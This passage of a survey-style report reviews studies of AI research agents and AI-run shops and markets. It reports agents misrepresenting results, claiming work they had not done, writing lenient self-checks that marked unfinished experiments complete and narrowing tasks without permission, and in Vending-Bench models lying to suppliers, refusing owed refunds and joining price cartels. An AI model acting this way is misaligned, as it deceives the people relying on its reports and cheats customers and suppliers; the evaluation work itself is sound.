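The zeros slightly understate the agents' performance, because missing one criterion was enough to fail. Required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation, were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, while only 83 missed the scientific targets themselves. If a pass in each group had required 90% of the criteria instead of all of them, Astra would have met the scientist's standard on 4 of its 15 papers. Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own work, so its lead over the other models should be treated with some caution. Such a bias is unlikely to explain why it failed all of its own papers.

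The integrity failures are harder to excuse. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Opus 4.8 made such claims in 9 of its 15 papers. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no misrepresented results in the final papers from the same model. They found five false or invented results from its subordinate agents, but the coordinating agent, which had been told to double-check their work, had removed them. Such an instruction may help a lot, although the two studies also used different criteria and tasks.

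### How the projects went wrong

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to find out why the agents fell short despite having so much time and guidance. They found *lenient self-checking* in 58 of the runs. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of the schedule, and then wrote a program that checked its work against the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete.

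In 34 runs, the agent recognised a problem but did not fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, acknowledged that its method had missed a target and had done worse on new materials, but wrote the paper anyway. In 21 runs, the agent narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. Changing a plan is normal in research, but a scientist who delegates a particular study needs to know whether the agent carried it out.

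Fei and colleagues found similar failures with AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks drawn from published research in seven fields. The agent receives the background and the unresolved problem but not the method or the result. Eight pairings of model and harness each attempted every task once, for 800 runs in total. An AI judge then checked the code, logs and data as well as the report for 45 kinds of failure that experts had identified by reading earlier runs.

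In 82.5% of runs, the agent found a critical flaw during its review and reported the conclusion unchanged. One agent discovered that its baseline was broken, didn't make the one-line fix, and opened its summary with a claim based on that baseline. Agents replaced the required measure with an easier one in 68% of runs. Engineering problems such as crashes made up only 8% of the failures the judge recorded. This fits the evidence from the shadow evaluations that the practical work is no longer the main obstacle.

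The rates are approximate because the judge made mistakes. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 15% of the failures the judge reported were ones the experts had not found, and it missed about 19% of the failures they had found. Overall, it reported slightly fewer failures than the experts did.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the basic weakness lies in the models, because the same failures appeared in all eight pairings of model and harness, but their design can't establish this. Six models ran only in Claude Code and the other two each ran in their own harness, so no model was tested in more than one. All eight pairings also followed the same six-stage procedure, which didn't force agents to act on their own reviews. The researchers themselves suggest that the software could refuse to accept a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim.

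### What the AI companies report

The companies that build the models have published more encouraging results. Kirgis and colleagues describe Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), in which agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model using guidance from a weaker one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed a limited human baseline. The work was long and the agents had to find their own methods, but software could score each attempt by testing the resulting model.

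In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. OpenAI produced these figures itself, but they describe useful work on real projects, which outside testers seldom see.

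These reports are consistent with the shadow evaluations, because an agent that completes a well-defined task with occasional help can save a researcher a lot of time even if it can't run a project. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction with a scale from 0 (people do everything) to 4 (the AI works autonomously). It places current research systems at level 2, because the AI does substantial work but people have to verify it.

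### Does a clear score explain the difference?

The agents in the companies' best results usually had a score to improve, while those in the shadow evaluations didn't. This probably matters because an agent with a score can see after every attempt whether its last change helped, so it can drop a bad idea without having to judge the idea itself. The harness can also run many attempts and keep the best one. In the shadow evaluations, the only guidance came from written reviews, and the agents could respond to these by adding another caveat.

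However, a clear target is not enough. The agents in *RECLAIM* had a specific published result to reproduce, yet most failed with computing time left. Some agents in AutoResearchEval cheated when they had a score. The companies' successes differ from the independent tests in other ways, including the models, the number of agents working in parallel and the choice of problem. Companies can also publish only their successes.

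AutoResearchEval contains 30 tasks with a score and 70 without. The two groups cover different fields and kinds of discovery, so comparing them wouldn't settle this question, and Fei and colleagues don't do so.

A better test would give the same agent the same question in two versions. The TabPFN question would suit this. In one version, the agent could test its alarm on a set of real changes in the data any number of times, while in the other it would get only the question, as before. Experts would grade all the papers without knowing which version had produced each one, and the testers would try every alarm on fresh data to catch any that had only been tuned to score well on the original set.

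A third version could leave the question open but have the harness reject the paper until the agent had dealt with its reviewer's main objection. If these papers were as good as those written with a score, agents would mainly need to be made to act on criticism they already receive. The repeat of the TabPFN project in Codex came fairly close to this setup, because the harness sent the agent back to work with a new review whenever it stopped early. That run did not produce a good paper, but the agent had little money left when it began to develop its chosen solution.

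Such a test would need far more than two questions. If a score raised the share of acceptable papers from 10% to 40%, testers would need about 30 questions in each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With three versions and the budget Kirgis and colleagues used, that means 90 runs and up to $270,000 for the models, plus the cost of the experiments and the experts' time.

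## Checking the scientific claims an agent makes

Suppose an agent analyses a file of gene measurements and reports that a particular gene marks the cells that line blood vessels. Anyone who wants to rely on this claim needs to check separately whether it is right, whether it follows from the measurements, and whether it is new. The agent can be right without using the file if it learned about the gene in training. It can also analyse mislabelled data carefully and reach a false conclusion that the data support. Even a claim that is right and well supported may already be in textbooks.

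An answer key shows only whether an agent's claim is right, and real research has no answer key. People therefore have to judge the claim by how the agent reached it, or check it independently, for example with a proof or a repeated experiment.

### How agents use the evidence they gather

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents reason in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. In some domains, such as simulating molecules, the method is well known and the agent has to carry it out correctly. In others, the agent has to form hypotheses and test them. In one of these, it has to identify unknown ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, testing the colour of a flame and watching for solids to form. The agent has only a little solution, so it can't try everything.

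The researchers ran three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B) in two harnesses. With enough guidance, the best agents scored nearly full marks on simulating molecules. But the best agents scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the ion task and of a task on working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of trajectories as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and link the steps that depended on each other. A result that an agent gathered but didn't use counted as ignored evidence. People who labelled 25 of the trajectories agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time.

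| Pattern | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| Ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

These figures may be less worrying than they sound. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in domains with a known method, where they did best, and least often (60%) in domains that required hypotheses, so ignoring a result must often have been harmless. An agent also has no belief to revise if its first guess is right. Figures for human scientists on the same tasks would make the comparison much clearer.

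The results from repeated runs are more worrying. On the ion and spectra tasks, the chance that an agent would succeed on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

Ríos-García and colleagues blame the models and conclude that better harnesses alone can't fix the problem. In their statistical analysis, the models' reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%. But the two harnesses differed mainly in the format of the tool calls, and neither made the agent test a hypothesis before committing to it. Their other experiment, which gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, is better evidence. Where the method was well known, one or two steps improved performance. On the ion and spectra tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This suggests a weakness in the models, though the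 newest of them dates from September 2025.

### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

Even a careful reading of a trajectory can't show what the answer depended on. Two agents might run the same analysis and give the same answer, even though only one would have answered differently if the data had been different. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) therefore changed the data and ran the agents again.

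Their main test uses 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question they made three altered versions of the files:

- One shuffled the cells and genes and renamed some labels, which should not affect the answer.
- One removed the evidence for the correct answer.
- One reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option.

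Before editing anything, they chose a simple statistic for each question, such as a gene's average activity in one type of cell. They recalculated it on every file to confirm that the edit had worked.

One question asks which of four genes identifies the cells that line blood vessels in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the file, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left". When they instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, so that the data supported PAX7, only 5 of 16 runs chose it.

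The table shows the results for all 18 questions. The last column, which Zhang and Li call *evidence-grounded accuracy*, counts a correct answer only if the agent also responded to both changes. When the evidence was missing, the agent had to change its answer or report that the data were inconclusive, and when the evidence supported a different answer, it had to choose that one.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after removal | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
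|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models together answered 95% of questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. They still received 77% of the credit after the evidence was removed. When the data was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

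Haiku, the least accurate of the five models, responded best to the evidence. This could be chance with so few models, and part of Haiku's lead comes from changing its answer without saying that anything was missing. But a model that knows more biology would plausibly rely on the file less.

One reasonable objection to this test is that a scientist who sees data that contradict well-established biology may be right to distrust the data. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. They also note that agents were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types, doing so in 67% of runs.

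Their best evidence comes from replacing the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while their accuracy with data barely changed. When the data were reversed, the models followed them in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The models could evidently read the reversed data, but their knowledge of the genes had been overriding it.

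The models were not always wrong to answer from known biology instead of the data. In one run, Sonnet 5 found that a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells was most active in the cones instead. It concluded that the gene's data looked mislabelled, and it said that its answer came from known biology. This was close to the truth, since Zhang and Li had moved the values themselves. A human colleague could defend that report, but it would be much harder to defend one that gave the expected answer without mentioning the conflict, because a reader would take the answer as a finding from the data.

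The agents did give some warning when asked directly. Only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal claimed that the data fully supported it, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the new evidence. Multiple-choice questions force an agent to commit to an answer. When Zhang and Li added the option "insufficient data", the credit awarded after removal fell from 77% to 31%, and no agent chose that option when the data were intact. Judges that saw the official answer had the same weakness as the benchmark, and usually gave higher marks to runs that ignored a reversal, until the researchers told them to mark down answers that the agent's own analysis didn't support.

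### A right result with a wrong explanation

An agent can also get a correct result from its data but explain it wrongly. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulation of a light detector in ice and asked them to find out whether the light's arrival times could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons.

Three of the five agents that received no hints measured how much of the light arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event's duration. At a distance of 10 metres, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents wrongly attributed this to electrons producing a sharper initial burst. Muon events delivered 37% of their light in the first nanosecond, compared with 17% for electron events. The agents' measure differed between the two because electron events are brighter. They contain about eight times as much light, so a few late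 arrivals stretch their duration and nearly everything else falls in the first quarter. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event are faint, the difference between the shares disappeared.

The method works at 10 metres whatever the explanation. But a scientist would use the explanation to predict where else the method should work, and this one would have led them to trust the method at distances where it fails.

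Eulig found that agents reached a right result with a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. One person classified the runs, and the paper claims only that the failure exists, not how common it is. Carrying out a given analysis was much easier for the agents. When the instructions included a sound measure, Opus calculated it correctly in all five runs and warned each time that it became unreliable at 25 metres. Another five agents received background information that contained a false claim, and all rejected the claim after looking at the data. One of them then defended its method with a figure of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73.

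Eulig proposes that the evaluator turn the agent's explanation into a prediction about a setting the agent didn't use as support, then test that prediction, often with data the agent already has. This check exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. Exposing the other three required a recalculation with a measure already known to be sound, which wouldn't be available for a real discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so nobody knows how many new cases they would catch. A wrong explanation can also lead to a correct prediction by luck.

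### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof sets out a mathematical argument in a language such as Lean, in enough detail for a program to confirm every step, so trust in the result doesn't have to depend on how well the agent reasoned. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks formal proof as the strongest way to verify a research claim, ahead of software tests and physical experiments, and places human judgement and the opinions of models near the bottom.

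On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. People have to find any errors in the rest.

The first errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total,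 which is a minimum because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

The model's success rate is also unclear. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 groups settled one problem, the rate would be about 9%, but the model may have solved others that OpenAI left out. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. The success rate can be low when every attempt is counted. An agent that had to prove its answers in Lean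 settled 9 of 353 open problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a piece of code proves the statement written in it, but a person still has to compare that statement with the claim in the announcement. Suppose an agent sets out to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a problem open since 1742, but the statement in its code covers only numbers below 100. Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement, even though those cases can be checked by hand and the original problem would remain unsolved.

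In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a prize of $1 million. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the result is probably right, but no computer has checked the proof that people can read.

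The other result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another million-dollar problem is to show that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part in October. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which had not yet come out.

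Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes that the statement OpenAI proved matches the official problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description excludes a weak form of existence unless other methods also establish properties of the theory, and he argues that OpenAI proved exactly this weak form. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official description, calls the proof a "very important milestone". It could be a milestone and still fall short of what the prize requires. Lean can't settle Woit's objection, because he objects to the choice of statement and not to any step in the proof.

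### Expert readers

When OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Experts can also understand a proof and build on it, which Lean can't do.

This worked well in May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians. Nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, and one of the nine, Will Sawin, found an explicit value for a quantity the original proof had left unspecified.

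Giving the October manuscripts the same attention, with nine mathematicians for each group of results, would take more than 3,300 mathematicians. Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown the paper straight in the bin.

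One of the most important manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers can't efficiently find even approximate solutions to many problems. It has a Lean proof, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release that apparently nobody yet understood the manuscript. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, complained that it cites earlier work without explaining why that work is relevant. If the formal statement is right, other mathematicians can rely on the result, but they can't learn new methods from the proof until they understand it.

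It also matters who chooses the experts. An advisory panel of mathematicians recommended that AI companies not give selected people early access to results, because this can bias the choice of reviewers and lend the company their reputations. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the panel wants companies to publish results openly, with Lean proofs and an account of how they chose the problems, and to pay for experts to study them. OpenAI published its October disproof of another well-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and two of the people due to check it had helped to propose the hypothesis in 1999. However, OpenAI gave a small group of physicists early access to its Yang–Mills proof.

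### Laboratory experiments

Outside mathematics, checks are slower and less conclusive. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares checking a proof with checking a new material. A program like Lean determines within seconds whether a proof is correct. Calculating whether a new material would be stable takes hours and gives only a rough indication. Trying to make the material can take months, and scientists then have to interpret what they have made.

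Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, an automated laboratory. Its developers reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how it had identified them. A physical experiment is good evidence only if the measurement can distinguish the claimed result from the alternatives.

Laboratory experiments have tested some agents' proposals. Ding and colleagues give the example of Robin, a system that proposed a possible drug for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Zhang and Li mention nanobodies, small proteins related to antibodies, that a team of agents designed and an experiment validated. These results are much better evidence than a convincing manuscript. But a drug candidate that works in a laboratory still has to work in patients, and in Robin's case people chose the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success.

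Repeating experiments is particularly important when an agent can easily generate many candidates. Suppose it proposes 100 compounds, none of which works, and the laboratory uses a test that wrongly passes 5% of useless compounds. About five will appear to work. If the laboratory tests those five again with fresh samples, there is still a 23% chance that at least one will pass again. Repeating the test in another laboratory is safer, because contaminated equipment in the first could produce the same false result twice.

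### Whether the result is new

No tool checks novelty the way Lean checks proofs. A literature search can show that a result is old, but it can't prove that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as "open" because he didn't know of a solution. The mathematics was right and finding the papers was useful, but other people had solved the problems.

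A new result can also reuse earlier ideas without crediting them. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. After the Navier–Stokes proof, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, made the more serious allegation that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Reading the proof can't show whether the ideas were taken, because two people can have the same idea independently. An investigator would need records of the model's training data and of the input it received while working on the proof. International Business Times notes that OpenAI didn't publish its prompts even for the October manuscripts.

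Developers of research agents often don't report checking for novelty. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that only 38% had any reported novelty check. This figure is less certain than their others because the people who classified the systems agreed less often about it.

### Useful tools, unreliable authors?

Eulig concludes that agents are reliable tools but unreliable co-authors, at least for discoveries based on simulations. Bisht and colleagues take a similar view of the natural sciences. They accept that agents already work as "co-scientists" alongside people, but argue that the agents' design makes them unsuited to working alone. For example, the published literature leaves out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge that scientists pick up in a laboratory, so a model trained on it can't learn them. Ríos-García and colleagues go further and say that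 the way such agents reason can't justify the scientific knowledge they produce.

The mathematical results show the limit of that last argument. A correct Lean proof justifies its conclusion even if the agent ignored evidence, guessed, or gave a bad explanation. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture survived expert review and led to further work. An agent whose reasoning can't be trusted can therefore still produce useful results if there is a strong way to check them. Bisht and colleagues accept this and explicitly exclude mathematics from their claim.

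For the natural sciences, the sceptics have the stronger case at present. Ding and colleagues identified nine systems that ran a complete loop, in which the results of one experiment determine the next without human help. Seven only reran computations, and the developers of another offered no outside check. The only one with external validation predates agents based on language models. The sample centres on computing research, so it could easily have missed good laboratory work. But even in computing, where others could rerun the experiments, 83% of the systems came with code but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

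Newer models may not solve this. The oldest evidence here comes from GPT-4o, but Zhang and Li saw strong recent models keep answers that the data no longer supported. A scientist who uses an agent to analyse data can use their method by hiding names that might reveal the expected answer, reversing part of the data, and checking whether the conclusion changes. This takes a few extra runs, which is far less work than a laboratory experiment based on a conclusion the data never supported.

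Agents may also be starting to choose research problems. Bisht and colleagues say that people still do this, and that choosing well takes judgement that current agents lack. But several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the questions in the October manuscripts. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, because they are so specialised or go against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked.

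## Agents in shops, offices and markets

A benchmark such as ShellBench fixes its everyday tasks and pass criteria before the agent starts work. In a shop or a market, the agent deals with customers who want lower prices, suppliers who want higher ones, and some people who try to trick it for fun. Their requests change from day to day. Mistakes cost real money, and there is no answer key, because nobody knows in advance what a shop should stock next week or what a broken bicycle is worth.

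Evaluators therefore judge such trials by their results. For a shop, they can measure profit, along with how often people intervened, which rules the agent broke, and how customers, suppliers and employees fared. These other measures matter because an agent might make money only through repeated help from staff or by refusing refunds it owes. When an agent bargains for someone, evaluators can compare the prices that different agents get for the same item and ask the people involved whether they were satisfied.

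### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025 in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Part of the trial was staged, since Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

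Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to supply harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost and sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

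Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the shop's customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A test of single replies would probably miss this error, because Claudius's reply to the employee was sensible.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

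A second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared over the phase and that the business opened machines in New York and London. The new harness showed the agent what it had paid for each item, kept records of customers, and let it collect payment before ordering. Anthropic's prompts also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic counts this check among the most effective changes, although it raised prices and lengthened waits.

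Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The customers, who were staff, also behaved differently because they were growing tired of pressing for discounts.

Several of the remaining errors involved rules that the agent didn't know or didn't apply. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a staff member as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. People stopped both plans, so the profit figures leave out what these mistakes might have cost.

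Anthropic also gave the system to Wall Street Journal reporters, who tried to break it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock and the business went bankrupt. The profit an agent makes from friendly colleagues is therefore a poor guide to how it would do with strangers who have something to gain.

### A shop with human employees

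*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how that experiment led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. One is Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two employees. It also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. It once failed to schedule any staff, and the shop stayed closed for three days.

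NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the shop's balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), an article in the German trade publication etailment, puts revenue at about $20,000 and the bill for the AI model at roughly the same. If Andon Labs pays that bill separately, the full loss is about $59,000 rather than $39,000. Revenue that only just covers the cost of the model leaves nothing for rent, wages or goods. Early losses don't prove that the business will fail, however, because a new shop has to buy shelves and stock before it can sell anything.

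In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* gives a fuller account. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. After a member of the lab's staff told it to search its records, Luna recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after a manager described earlier conversations about the employee's performance and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

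This is weak evidence that an agent can manage staff, because people noticed the problem, supplied the missing facts and prompted the decision. The accounts also disagree about what Luna did before the decision. Etailment reports that Luna gave no warning over 27 late arrivals, while Business2Community reports that it had given warnings and extra training. An evaluator would need the logs to find out what happened.

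### What a simulated shop can and can't reproduce

Testing an agent in a real shop is slow and expensive, and the test can't be repeated under the same conditions. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a vending machine business instead. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, restocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

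In a separate version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances from both versions, along with how the agents behaved:

| Model | Alone, six runs | Arena, four games | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
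| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – | Proposed or joined price cartels in earlier Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

A simulated year cost $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, and subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's balance. This is an estimate of what is possible, not of what an ordinary shopkeeper would earn.

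The simulation is a good test of whether an agent can keep its accounts in order and bargain sensibly over thousands of steps, and evaluators can repeat it as often as their budget allows. It doesn't reproduce colleagues who spend months finding new ways to trick the agent, employees who arrive late, or obscure laws such as one about onions. Anthropic says such simulations "only get you so far" and gives this as one reason for running a real shop.

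Claudius was too generous, whereas several of the newer models in the simulation were dishonest. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 per soda when it was paying its current supplier $1.35, and the competitor matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

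The difference may come from the models, which are a year or more newer, or from the instructions. Agents in Vending-Bench are told that only their bank balance will count, so a lie that secures a discount raises the score. According to etailment, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models were more profitable. The September results don't fit that pattern, because the model with the highest balance was also the one that never lied.

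### Agents on both sides of a deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when agents represent both buyer and seller. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then spent a week posting offers, haggling and closing deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

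Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants didn't know which version was real until the end, when they exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus markets. In that version, the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. (One man found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.)

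The random assignment makes it possible to estimate how much the model mattered:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Satisfaction with each deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.2 points higher, not statistically significant |

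The median item sold for $12, so each price effect was about a fifth of that. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. The estimated effects could be slightly too high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

Instructions to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of this was because those sellers had asked for more in the first place.

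Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, at 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's, where 4 means fair to both sides. The rankings are less clear. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. Even if two-thirds of all users preferred Opus, a test with 28 people would fail to detect it more than half the time. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and strangers might bargain harder.

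A better negotiator can outmatch an agent, and the order of offers can also bias its choice. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times more advantage than offering better quality. Those models are now old, but evaluators can easily repeat the check with new ones by changing only the order in which offers arrive and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

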